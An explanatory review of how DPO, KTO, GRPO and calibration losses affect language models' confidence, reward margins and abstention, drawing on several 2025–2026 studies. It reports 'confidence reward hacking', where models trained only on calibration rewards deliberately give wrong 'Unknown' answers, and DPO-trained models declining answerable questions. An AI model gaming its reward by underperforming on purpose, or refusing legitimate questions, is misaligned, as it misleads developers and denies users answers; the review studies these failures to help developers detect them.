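*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that reinforces answers with above-average rewards. All three methods used the same underlying data, with 5,000 examples per task, and ran for 1,600 steps.

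In four of the seven test tasks the model picks a label. These are BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), CommonsenseQA (multiple choice), AG News (sorting articles by topic) and HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a text). The researchers took the probability of the model's label and divided it by the total probability of all the allowed labels. In the other three tasks the model writes its own answer: GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with and without retrieved documents. There, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and computed

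$$c = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{Yes})}{\pi_\theta(\text{Yes}) + \pi_\theta(\text{No})}.$$

The averages over the seven tasks were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

DPO left the model with more than three times the expected calibration error (ECE) of supervised training, at nearly the same accuracy. It still reduced ECE from the starting model's 0.163 to 0.117. Xie and colleagues write that DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but relative to the starting model this is true only for AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

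They attribute the fall in ECE to better accuracy, and their detailed results support this. On the four labelling tasks, average accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.5%, while mean confidence rose from 98.5% to 99.4%. The model was almost always nearly certain before and after DPO, so ECE fell because fewer of its answers were wrong. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which left little room for its confidence to rise. Starting with a well-calibrated model would better test whether DPO causes overconfidence.

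The DPO model differs most clearly from the supervised model in its least confident answers. In the least confident tenth of its CommonsenseQA answers, the DPO model had a mean confidence of 90% and was right 45% of the time. For the supervised model, both figures were about 46%.

The DPO model was sometimes underconfident. In the four least confident tenths of its TriviaQA answers, it gave "Yes" a probability of almost zero, although 14% to 27% of those answers were correct. Confidence moved to both extremes, as the formula for Yes-or-No pairs predicts. But the starting model showed much the same pattern, so DPO can't be the only cause.

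A confidence threshold is nearly useless when most confidence scores are close to 0 or 1. Xie and colleagues tested a system that retrieves documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with retrieval only from 25% to 31%. With the supervised model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to control how often the system retrieved documents. They did not run this test on the DPO model, but nine tenths of its TriviaQA answers had a confidence very close to 0 or 1.

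The fall in average AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from GSM8K, where AUROC dropped from 0.773 to 0.629, while the average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. The DPO model got only about 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so the AUROC there depends on few errors. All the tests used tasks the model had trained on, so the comparison doesn't show how any of the three methods affects calibration on new kinds of question.

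### Pairs with an empty rejected response

Xie and colleagues used unusual preference pairs in this experiment. For the labelling tasks and the Yes-or-No checks, the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected response was a random wrong label. For the GSM8K and TriviaQA answers, the chosen response was a correct answer the model had written itself, and the rejected response was an empty string.

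A model can give an answer a higher implicit reward than an empty string without learning anything about correctness. If the training software scores the end-of-sequence token, the model can widen the margin just by becoming less likely to end its response immediately. Otherwise, the empty response has no tokens to score, so its implicit reward is always zero and the margin equals the chosen reward.

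Neither kind of pair contains a wrong solution for the model to avoid, so training could also make faulty solutions more likely if they share the style of the chosen ones. In ordinary preference data, both responses are usually real attempts, and the model has to separate them by content, style or tone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how ordinary pairs would affect a model's mathematics or trivia answers.

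The experiment is more informative about confidence, because the Yes-or-No pairs did contain a real wrong response. The empty strings could still have affected the Yes-or-No probabilities indirectly, since all the pairs train the same parameters. Finding out would require a run without the empty strings. None of the pairs came from people choosing between an assured answer and a cautious one, so the experiment tests how DPO affects confidence when it trains on correct and incorrect labels, not how much confidence would rise if raters simply preferred a confident tone.

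### Adding a calibration term: CATTO

Parikh, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, ran DPO on a model that had just been through supervised fine-tuning, again with Qwen3 4B. They compared it with DPO plus an extra loss term meant to keep confidence in line with correctness. At each position $t$ in a recorded response, let $c_t$ be the probability of the model's most likely token. The method estimates whether the model is right from the recorded token's probability, $p_t^{*}$, and that of the most likely alternative, $\bar p_t$:

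$$\tilde z_t = \sigma(p_t^{*} - \bar p_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\tilde z_t(1-c_t) + (1-\tilde z_t)\,c_t\big].$$

For rejected responses, $1-\tilde z_t$ replaces $\tilde z_t$. Training minimises the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the calibration losses of the two responses.

They tested on five classification and multiple-choice datasets. In the in-distribution tests they trained and tested on the same dataset, and in the out-of-distribution tests they trained on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested on the other five. Averaged over the five datasets, the results were:

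| | Accuracy, in distribution | ECE, in distribution | Accuracy, out of distribution | ECE, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.2% | 0.251 | 28.0% | 0.258 |
| DPO | 70.0% | 0.250 | 32.1% | 0.279 |
| DPO with CATTO | 70.5% | 0.212 | 32.4% | 0.222 |

DPO barely changed average ECE in distribution. It raised ECE by at most 1.6 points on four datasets and lowered it by 2.3 on the fifth. It did more harm out of distribution. On ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, accuracy rose by 6.3 points but ECE rose by 5.9. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence must have risen by about 12 points, twice as much as its accuracy.

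That is the clearest case in either experiment of confidence rising faster than accuracy. But ANLI has only three labels, so 37% accuracy is barely better than guessing, and the out-of-distribution results mostly describe models that could hardly do the task.

Adding CATTO to DPO lowered ECE on every dataset, by 2.2 to 7.6 points in distribution and 1.5 to 10.4 points out of distribution. Accuracy changed by −1.3 to +3.2 points. ECE was still between 0.15 and 0.31, so the models' confidence was far from reliable.

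The supervised models were also badly calibrated here, which complicates the claim that supervised training produces calibration by itself. On CommonsenseQA, Xie and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.014 after supervised training, while Parikh and colleagues measured 0.258 with a model of the same family and size. The difference is probably because the second group trained their model to write out its reasoning before answering. Once the written reasoning reaches an option, the model assigns that option's label a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning is wrong. The log score rewards the model for predicting the next token given the text so far, and that text may already contain the mistake.

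It is not clear why CATTO works. Parikh and colleagues derive it from the average of $|c-Z|$, where $Z$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. They prove that this average is never smaller than ECE, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on ECE. But the average is not a proper scoring rule. For predictions that are right 70% of the time, it is 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so minimising it favours certainty over calibration. The training loss has the same flaw on chosen responses, because whenever $\tilde z_t$ is above one half, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises to 1.

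The benefit may come from the rejected responses, where the swapped target lowers the model's confidence in tokens it would otherwise favour. The choice of restraint in the loss may also matter little. In distribution, a version that replaced CATTO's formula with cross-entropy, a loss based on the log score, came within 1.7 points of CATTO's ECE on every dataset. But out of distribution, its ECE was 11 points higher than CATTO's on SNLI, an older test similar to ANLI.

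Parikh and colleagues also tested whether confidence could help to choose between answers. Each model generated eight candidates, and they kept the one with the highest confidence:

| | One answer, SNLI | Best of eight, SNLI | One answer, ANLI | Best of eight, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.4% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| DPO | 75.4% | 68.5% | 72.0% | 68.5% |
| DPO with CATTO | 78.5% | 82.8% | 72.5% | 81.5% |

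Choosing answers by confidence made the DPO model less accurate than taking its usual answer. In-distribution ECE was a poor indicator of this, because DPO barely changed it on ANLI and raised it by only 1.6 points on SNLI.

### When training rewards only calibration

A model can also have a low ECE after it has stopped answering correctly. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give an answer and state their confidence in it, varying the reward for right and wrong answers. When the Brier score or the log score was the only reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell to 0.03% or less on all four of their datasets.

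Both rules are strictly proper, so for a given answer, a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true confidence, but the model also chooses the answer. Under the Brier score, a model that has a 70% chance of being right and reports 70% confidence has an expected score of $-0.7 \times 0.3 = -0.21$. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets 0, the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and describe models that reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

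Such a model has an ECE of practically zero, because it claims to be almost never right and is almost never right. A developer who chose checkpoints by ECE alone would pick it over any model that tried to answer. The Brier score would not help, since it too would be nearly perfect. The usual remedy is to reward correct answers as well, but the balance matters. The table shows accuracy on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied texts, from which the researchers had removed two texts per question at random. The third column gives the expected reward for an honest report when the chance of being right is $p$:

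| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $0$ | $p$ | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| $-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | $-p(1-p)$ | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $1-2(1-c)^2$ | $-2c^2$ | $p(2p-1)$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| $1-(1-c)^2$ | $-c^2$ | $p^2$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The reward in the last row always rises with the chance of being right, and accuracy stayed close to that of the model trained only for correctness. The same reward also produced well-calibrated confidence on BigMath, a set of mathematics problems.

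In the third row, the expected reward is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so a deliberate wrong answer earns a higher expected reward on any question that the model would probably get wrong. Accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The same reward left accuracy almost unchanged on BigMath and reduced it to nearly zero on DeepMath-103K, another mathematics dataset. The formula therefore shows when a model could gain by answering wrongly, but not whether training will lead it to do so. A developer who trains for calibration needs to check accuracy at each level of difficulty, because a model could meet a minimum accuracy on mostly easy questions despite a large loss of accuracy on hard ones.

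## KTO, and separation by surface features

The cases so far in which the margin grew but behaviour did not improve all involved DPO or a variant of it. KTO developers watch a similar margin, and according to Hugging Face's manual page for KTO, a rising margin means better answers. The page supports this with a plot of the margin and one sample answer from Qwen2 0.5B, a small open model, about the best programming language. The answer says that Java is known for its support of .NET, which is a separate platform made by Microsoft. The page does not include an answer from the model before KTO training for comparison.

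### The case for trusting a KTO margin

KTO's loss includes a safeguard that DPO lacks, a reference point that grows as the model diverges from the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a model cannot make progress by bluntly raising the reward of a desirable example, because the reference point rises too, so the model has to learn what makes the example desirable. If this worked perfectly, a growing reward margin would be good evidence that the model had learned to tell good answers from bad ones.

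Their benchmark results are also encouraging. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a derivative of Mistral-7B, for one pass through UltraFeedback. They then measured its accuracy on a broad exam (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH):

| | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
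| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO with a DPO-like value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 |
| KTO with a linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 28.8 |

Standard KTO beat DPO on all four tests, including by 13.5 points on GSM8K. The last two rows show altered versions of KTO that help explain how its margin grows.

A comparison by other researchers points the same way. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, conclude that DPO and KTO lead in factual accuracy. They started from one supervised LLaMA-7B model and trained it with several methods on general instructions and safety data. A larger model then judged whether each answer was at least as factual as a reference answer. For summaries, a separate classifier looked for unsupported claims instead. None of these test sets came from the training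 data:

| | General instructions | Harder instructions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 62.0% | 75.8% | 83.0% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% |
| DPO | 63.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% |

KTO's eight-point gain on harder instructions is too large to be chance on 533 prompts. But for instructions, Janiak and colleagues define factuality as both accuracy and completeness, which may favour longer answers. The judge also rated KTO's answers less concise than the supervised model's. On summaries, where the classifier checked only for unsupported claims, all four methods scored about the same.

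KTO's lead over PPO is also doubtful. The PPO error rates in another table of the same paper would put PPO at 65.7% and 84.2% on the two instruction sets, level with KTO. The judge agreed with people on factuality only 77.6% of the time.

In the safety tests, KTO cut the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 17.4% to 4.5% when the requests came from the same source as the training data. On one unfamiliar set, KTO cut the rate from 91.4% to 37.1%, while DPO cut it to 2.6%. Held-out preference pairs from the training source would not have revealed this difference, because they contain no requests from the unfamiliar set. DPO's advantage may be specific to the model. When the comparison was repeated with Qwen2, the KTO-trained model complied with 15.8% of the unfamiliar requests and the DPO-trained model with 42.1%.

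These results support a modest version of Hugging Face's claim. KTO is designed to separate desirable from undesirable responses, and models often answer better after training with it. But the results come from comparing finished models, so they don't show that the checkpoint or run with the larger margin is better. Janiak and colleagues don't report margins or calibration, and the factual accuracy they measure is not the same as honesty.

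### How the gap grows

The safeguard depends on the estimate of the reference point, which comes from mismatched prompts and responses. Suppose half of a batch is desirable, and the model learns to recognise desirable responses by some surface feature, whatever the prompt. Their log-ratios rise by $a$, and those of the undesirable responses fall by $b$. Since the feature works for any prompt, the mismatched pairs change by the same amounts, and the estimate becomes

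$$\hat z_0 = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{a-b}{2}\Big).$$

If the undesirable responses fall at least as far as the desirable ones rise, the estimate is zero and does nothing to slow training, while the reward margin is $\beta(a+b)$. The safeguard can therefore miss the kind of blunt change it should prevent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that the estimate of KTO's reference point may be too low because a model can learn to make undesirable responses less likely regardless of the prompt. They also note that the estimate quickly approaches zero when developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on the desirable responses, and suggest setting it to zero in such cases. The reference point still seems to help in other settings, since removing it lowered scores by about four points on both GSM8K and BBH. The estimate also needs enough examples to average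 over. Hugging Face recommends processing at least four at a time, because accumulating many smaller batches into one large update does not improve the estimate.

KTO also differs from DPO in which examples it learns from. Let $u = \beta(r_\theta - z_0)$ be a desirable example's reward relative to the reference point. KTO's push on that example is proportional to $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, while DPO's push on a pair with margin $m$ is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$:

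| $u$ or $m$ | KTO's push | DPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO and KTO both change the model little on examples it has already learned. But DPO changes it most on pairs it gets badly wrong, whereas KTO barely changes it on such examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient tends to zero as its reward, relative to the reference point, becomes extreme in either direction, as long as the gradient of its log-probability stays bounded.

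All examples start with a reward of zero, so none is extreme at first. A desirable example's reward falls to an extreme when updates for other examples make the response less likely. Suppose a dataset has 100 desirable responses, of which 90 are ordinary answers and 10 explain that the question can't be answered. Training raises the reward of the ordinary answers to +3, but the model's increasingly confident style lowers the reward of the other ten to −4. If the reference point is zero, KTO's upward push on those ten is then only 7% as strong as it was at the start.

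The mean desirable reward in this example is still +2.3. If the mean undesirable reward is −2, the margin is 4.3 and both rewards have moved in the right direction. But at a beta of 0.1, the log-probability of each admission of ignorance has fallen by 40. A developer could detect this by plotting the rewards of those ten examples separately.

Ignoring difficult examples can be an advantage. Human feedback contains mistakes, and Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a desirable example with a very low reward may be mislabelled. When they changed the value function so that badly misjudged examples kept their full influence on training, as in DPO, accuracy fell by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. Ignoring difficult examples could do harm if they are rare but correct, as admissions of ignorance might be. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data when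 a model learns too little from difficult examples.

The class weights can't fix this, because they treat all desirable examples alike. Raising $\lambda_D$ would increase the weight on the 90 ordinary answers as much as on the other ten. The weights also don't appear in the formula for the margin, though they can affect behaviour a great deal. In the Zephyr experiment, lowering $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 0.5 reduced the BBH score from 52.6 to 30.5.

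The version with a linear value function comes closest to testing the margin itself. There, the push never fades. With equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples and both weights at 1, the reference point cancels out and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{mean desirable reward} - \text{mean undesirable reward}\big).$$

This loss trains the model only to widen the reward margin. The resulting model scored 6.1 on BBH, compared with 46.3 before preference training. Its other scores stayed close to the starting model's or slightly above, so it had not broken down completely. BBH counts exact matches, so some of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format. The result is from one model and the table gives no margins, but it is a good reason not to treat a larger KTO margin as better in itself.

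### Dates, keywords and "no answer"

A reward margin shows that training has separated two groups of responses, but not which feature separates them. In DPO, the two responses in a pair share a prompt, but KTO doesn't require this, so the margin can come from differences between the prompts. If users mostly give a thumbs-up on easy questions and a thumbs-down on hard ones, training can widen the margin by making the recorded answers to hard questions less likely, without improving the model's ability to answer them.

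Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, deliberately added misleading features to training data. In one condition, for example, the correct answers to questions about a document contained a date and the wrong ones did not. They trained three Llama models, of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO. The misleading pattern was present in either 10% or 90% of the data, and the tests covered a wider range of questions without it. These are average accuracies at 10% and then 90%:

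| Misleading pattern | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths: every correct answer is between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Documents: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: correct answers come late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
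| Documents: every chosen answer is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

Most of the patterns did little harm to DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference training can be relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised training does better on questions about documents.

The preference-trained models may be robust partly because training changed them so little. On the document questions, DPO and KTO scored between 29% and 32% in every condition except "no answer". Both trained for one pass in large batches of 512, whereas supervised training ran for three passes at a higher learning rate. The results include no scores from before training, so a model that learned without picking up the misleading feature would look the same as one that barely learned anything.

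Some of the features may not have been very misleading. The example for the date condition asks when a motorcycle racer made his championship debut, so the correct answer has to contain a date.

The "no answer" condition reduced accuracy the most. KTO's average fell by more than ten points, and the 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 29.7% to 6.9%. Presumably the models had learned to reply "no answer" to questions they could have answered, but the study measures only accuracy, not how often the models gave that reply.

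Shuieh and colleagues don't report reward margins, so their experiments can't show how much of a margin came from the added features, but that share could be large. If 90% of pairs have a date only in the chosen response, a rule that picks the response with a date orders those pairs correctly and gets half of the rest right by guessing. It reaches 95% accuracy without using the questions.

### A missing reasoning block in CantoneseLLM v2

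Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, recorded which feature separated most of their preference pairs. They adapted two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, to reason and answer in Cantonese. The models write their reasoning in a marked block before the final answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model left the block empty in 64.5% of its responses, probably because the team had removed the reasoning from a quarter of its training examples. The team then used DPO to restore the reasoning.

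Cheng and colleagues sampled four responses from the model for each of about 61,000 prompts, two of them with an extra instruction to be extremely detailed. They originally planned to label those two as good. For the 8B model, however, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as the judge, rated the responses without the instruction higher on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed ones higher on 19.9%. They therefore selected pairs by a score based mostly on the judge's ratings. If they had kept the original labels, a rising margin would have meant that the model was learning to imitate the lower-rated group.

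In the resulting data, 88.1% of the 8B model's pairs differed in whether the response had a reasoning block at all, compared with 1.3% of the 30B model's pairs:

| | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ by a reasoning block | 88.1% | 1.3% |
| Final reward accuracy on validation pairs | 99.2% | 92.6% |
| Benchmark score before supervised fine-tuning | 69.5 | 74.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.0 | 61.9 |
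| After DPO | 59.2 | 64.2 |

The 8B model reached a validation accuracy of 98.5% at step 100 of 724. If the validation pairs had the same mix as the full dataset, checking for a reasoning block and guessing on the other pairs would have given about 94%. The model had therefore learned something beyond the presence of the block, but most of its accuracy could have come from that feature.

Within a fifth of the run, the chosen reward had risen to about 95 and the rejected reward had fallen to about −76, leaving little to learn from the pairs. These figures probably have not been multiplied by the beta of 0.1, but even after scaling the margin would be about 17, where DPO's gradient weight on a pair is less than a ten-millionth of its maximum. Cheng and colleagues report that most of the 8B run's steps carried no information and that both runs would look successful on the training curves. They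 judged the models' outputs instead.

The 8B model did recover its reasoning in free generation. On eight test prompts, it produced no empty reasoning blocks, and the total length of its reasoning rose from 211 tokens to 2,652. Eight prompts is a small test, but benchmark scores also rose in every category, recovering about half of what the model had lost in supervised training.

A surface feature therefore carried over from the pairs to the model's own responses, unlike the refusals in Manacá-1B. This is probably because the 8B model already wrote some reasoning in about a third of its responses, so DPO only had to make that more common. Whether a block is empty or full also depends largely on the first token inside it, whereas the reward for a refusal can come from dozens of later tokens.

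The 30B model already wrote reasoning most of the time, but often got stuck in loops. DPO cut the share of benchmark responses that hit the length limit from 24.9% to 12.5%. The model's MMLU score rose by 15.9 points, while its scores in the other four categories changed by between −2.3 and +0.5 points.

Training also made answers less likely to follow the benchmark's instruction to give only the letter of the chosen option. The share that followed it fell from 99% before supervised fine-tuning to 70% after it and 10% after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the 30B model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4, and 29 of its 84 responses did not start with an option letter. The scoring program looks for the letter at the start of the response, so some of the drop may come from format rather than lost knowledge, and the benchmark scores after DPO are probably too low.

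Cheng and colleagues trace this to how they selected the pairs. The chosen response had to have a longer final answer than the rejected one, and the selection score didn't reward following instructions. A rule that always picked the longer final answer would have ordered every pair correctly for both models. Developers can find such shortcuts before training by testing simple rules on their pairs. For a feature that separates only some pairs, such as the reasoning block, they can also compute reward accuracy on the pairs where that feature is the same.

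## Abstention training: gains on unanswerable questions and losses on answerable ones

In the "no answer" experiment by Shuieh and colleagues, models apparently learned to decline questions they could have answered. Training a model with DPO to admit ignorance carries the same risk, because it can make "I don't know" more likely on all questions, not just those where it is the right response.

A small case comes from prajwal55, in *slm-125m-dpo*, the card for a 125-million-parameter model that answers questions about American court decisions and company filings. Each prompt includes a passage, and the model should answer from that passage alone. Its supervised training data contained 8,000 answers and no examples of declining, so it invented an answer whenever the passage didn't contain one. The developer then trained it with DPO on 1,210 preference pairs and tried several settings, along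 with PPO:

| | Declined, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Token F1, answerable | KL from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.590 | 0 |
| DPO, beta 0.1, one pass | 60.3% | 26.3% | 0.456 | 0.316 |
| DPO, beta 0.1, two passes | 66.1% | 34.7% | 0.400 | 0.679 |
| DPO, beta 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.585 | 0.023 |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.592 | 0.017 |
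| PPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.563 | 0.063 |

The published version was trained with a single pass at a beta of 0.1. It declined to answer 60.3% of 121 held-out questions that the passage did not answer, and 26.3% of questions that the passage did answer. Token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, fell by nearly a quarter on 1,003 answerable questions.

This is one developer's report on one very small model, and prajwal55 warns against drawing general conclusions about DPO from it. With 121 questions, the 60.3% figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The card gives no reward margins, so we can't tell whether the training metrics would have revealed the needless refusals.

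The F1 scores suggest that the DPO model was not very selective about which answerable questions it declined. If a refusal scores zero and the remaining answers did not change, the supervised model had averaged an F1 of about 0.51 on the questions the DPO model declined and 0.62 on the others. The declined questions were somewhat harder for the supervised model, but it had answered many of them reasonably well.

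The preference pairs may explain this. They were meant to teach the model to decline when the passage doesn't support an answer, and to keep every claim traceable to the passage when it does. If there were no other pairs, none penalised declining an answerable question. The model could then widen the margin on the abstention pairs by making refusal wording more likely after any passage. Menezes and colleagues reduced a similar problem in Manacá-1B by adding helpful answers to the training data.

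No run with a KL divergence below about 0.06 declined to answer, and the developer also concludes from this that abstention has a threshold. But no run ended between 0.063 and 0.316, so abstention could have begun anywhere in that range. The tests also used greedy decoding, which would make even a gradual change look sudden, because a refusal appears only once its opening words become the most likely.

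The PPO run shows reward rising with no change in behaviour, though PPO is not a preference-pair method like DPO. According to *slm-125m-ppo*, the same developer's card for that run, the reward rose to 3.6 times its starting value while the model still declined none of the 121 questions. PPO can only reinforce what the model already writes, and 4,000 sampled answers to unanswerable questions included no refusals. The reward model would have favoured refusals, since it gave those written by a larger model a median score of 9.6, compared with −0.3 for the small model's own responses. DPO could learn from written refusals in the dataset even though the model never produced any.

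### Weighing wrong answers against needless refusals

Whether the DPO model is better than the supervised one depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-L$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

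With $L = 1$, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With $L = 9$, it should answer only if it is at least 90% sure.

To compare two models, one also needs the share of questions that are unanswerable, $u$. Let $a$ be the supervised model's accuracy on answerable questions, and let $g$ and $f$ be the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions that the model declines after training. The supervised model never declined, so all of these refusals are new. Each refusal of an unanswerable question saves $L$, and each refusal of an answerable one gives up an expected $a - L(1-a)$. Training therefore improves the average score when

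$$g\,L\,u > f\,(1-u)\,\big[a - L(1-a)\big].$$

At an assumed accuracy of 80% and a penalty of 1, a needless refusal costs 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. The condition becomes $0.603u > 0.263 \times 0.6 \times (1-u)$, so the DPO model scores better only if more than about 21% of questions are unanswerable. Other assumptions move this point a long way:

| Penalty $L$ | Confidence needed to answer | Unanswerable share needed, 80% accuracy | Unanswerable share needed, 60% accuracy |
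|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Never better | Never better |
| 0.25 | 20% | 57% | 47% |
| 1 | 50% | 21% | 8% |
| 3 | 75% | 3% | Always better |

The true accuracy is uncertain because the developer scored answers by word overlap. In *slm-125m-sft*, the card for the supervised model, 60.1% of answers count as substantially correct and 10.5% as clearly wrong, with the rest in between. The calculation also treats the needlessly declined questions as no harder than average. They were probably somewhat harder, so the real break-even point is a little lower.

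A third option is a model that declines every question, which always scores zero. At 80% accuracy and a penalty of 1, the DPO model scores below zero once about 53% of questions are unanswerable, so it is the best of the three only when between 21% and 53% are unanswerable. A developer who knows roughly what users will ask can estimate the share of unanswerable questions and check whether it falls in that range.

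The same rule applies to the choice between one and two passes. The developer writes that the first checkpoint "strictly dominates" the second, because the second pass added 5.8 points of correct refusals and 8.4 points of needless ones. But under the same assumptions, the second checkpoint scores better once the share of unanswerable questions reaches just under half. The 5.8 points represent only seven of the 121 questions. Those questions also helped to choose the checkpoint, so they are no longer a strictly held-out test of it.

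A single combined score can hide the trade-off. *slm125m-live-sft · cautious* describes a supervised model of the same size, tested on 1,500 reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD v2, of which 49% had no answer. The model declined 80.7% of the unanswerable questions and 55.1% of the answerable ones. Its exact-match score rose from 0 before fine-tuning to 49.1. SQuAD v2 counts a correct refusal as a match, so about 40 of those points came from refusals, and a program that declined every question would have scored 49.

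### Why accuracy tests favour guessing

Most benchmarks set $L$ to zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason language models still invent facts after post-training. If a test gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which a refusal could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

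Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to model selection as well as training. Suppose two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when uncertain and the other always guesses. The one that guesses will score higher on every test that marks answers only right or wrong, so a developer who picks checkpoints by accuracy will tend to pick it. For the 125-million-parameter model, a developer who looked only at answerable questions would have rejected every DPO checkpoint that had learned to abstain. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of established benchmarks, because a few additional hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

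They propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule solved for $L$, so a threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. Stating the threshold makes the test fair, since the right decision depends on it. Evaluators could then vary $t$ and see whether the model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises.

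Telling models the penalty for wrong answers doesn't necessarily make them abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could decline to answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong, even though a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. The proposed scoring would expose this failure.

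In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) traces the threshold rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970 and applies it to published results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o ranked second of eight models on accuracy, getting 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. When one point was subtracted for each wrong answer, it dropped to sixth, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which got 5.1% right but declined three quarters of the questions. All eight models scored below zero, so a program that always declined would have ranked first.

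These models date from 2024, so their ranking can't be used to judge current ones. But the example shows why comparing models under a single penalty is not enough, since a useless system can get the top score. Ravikumar recommends reporting scores over a range of penalties, alongside the share of questions declined. The proposal covers only refusals due to missing knowledge. Refusals for safety reasons need a separate score, because a model that declines a dangerous request may know the answer.

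### Legal reward models that prefer refusals

DPO can also train a model to recognise when another model should have declined. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs built from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten retrieved passages, but in half of the versions the researchers removed the passage that supported the answer. Four models wrote responses, and a fifth labelled them. When the supporting passage was missing, the chosen response was a refusal.

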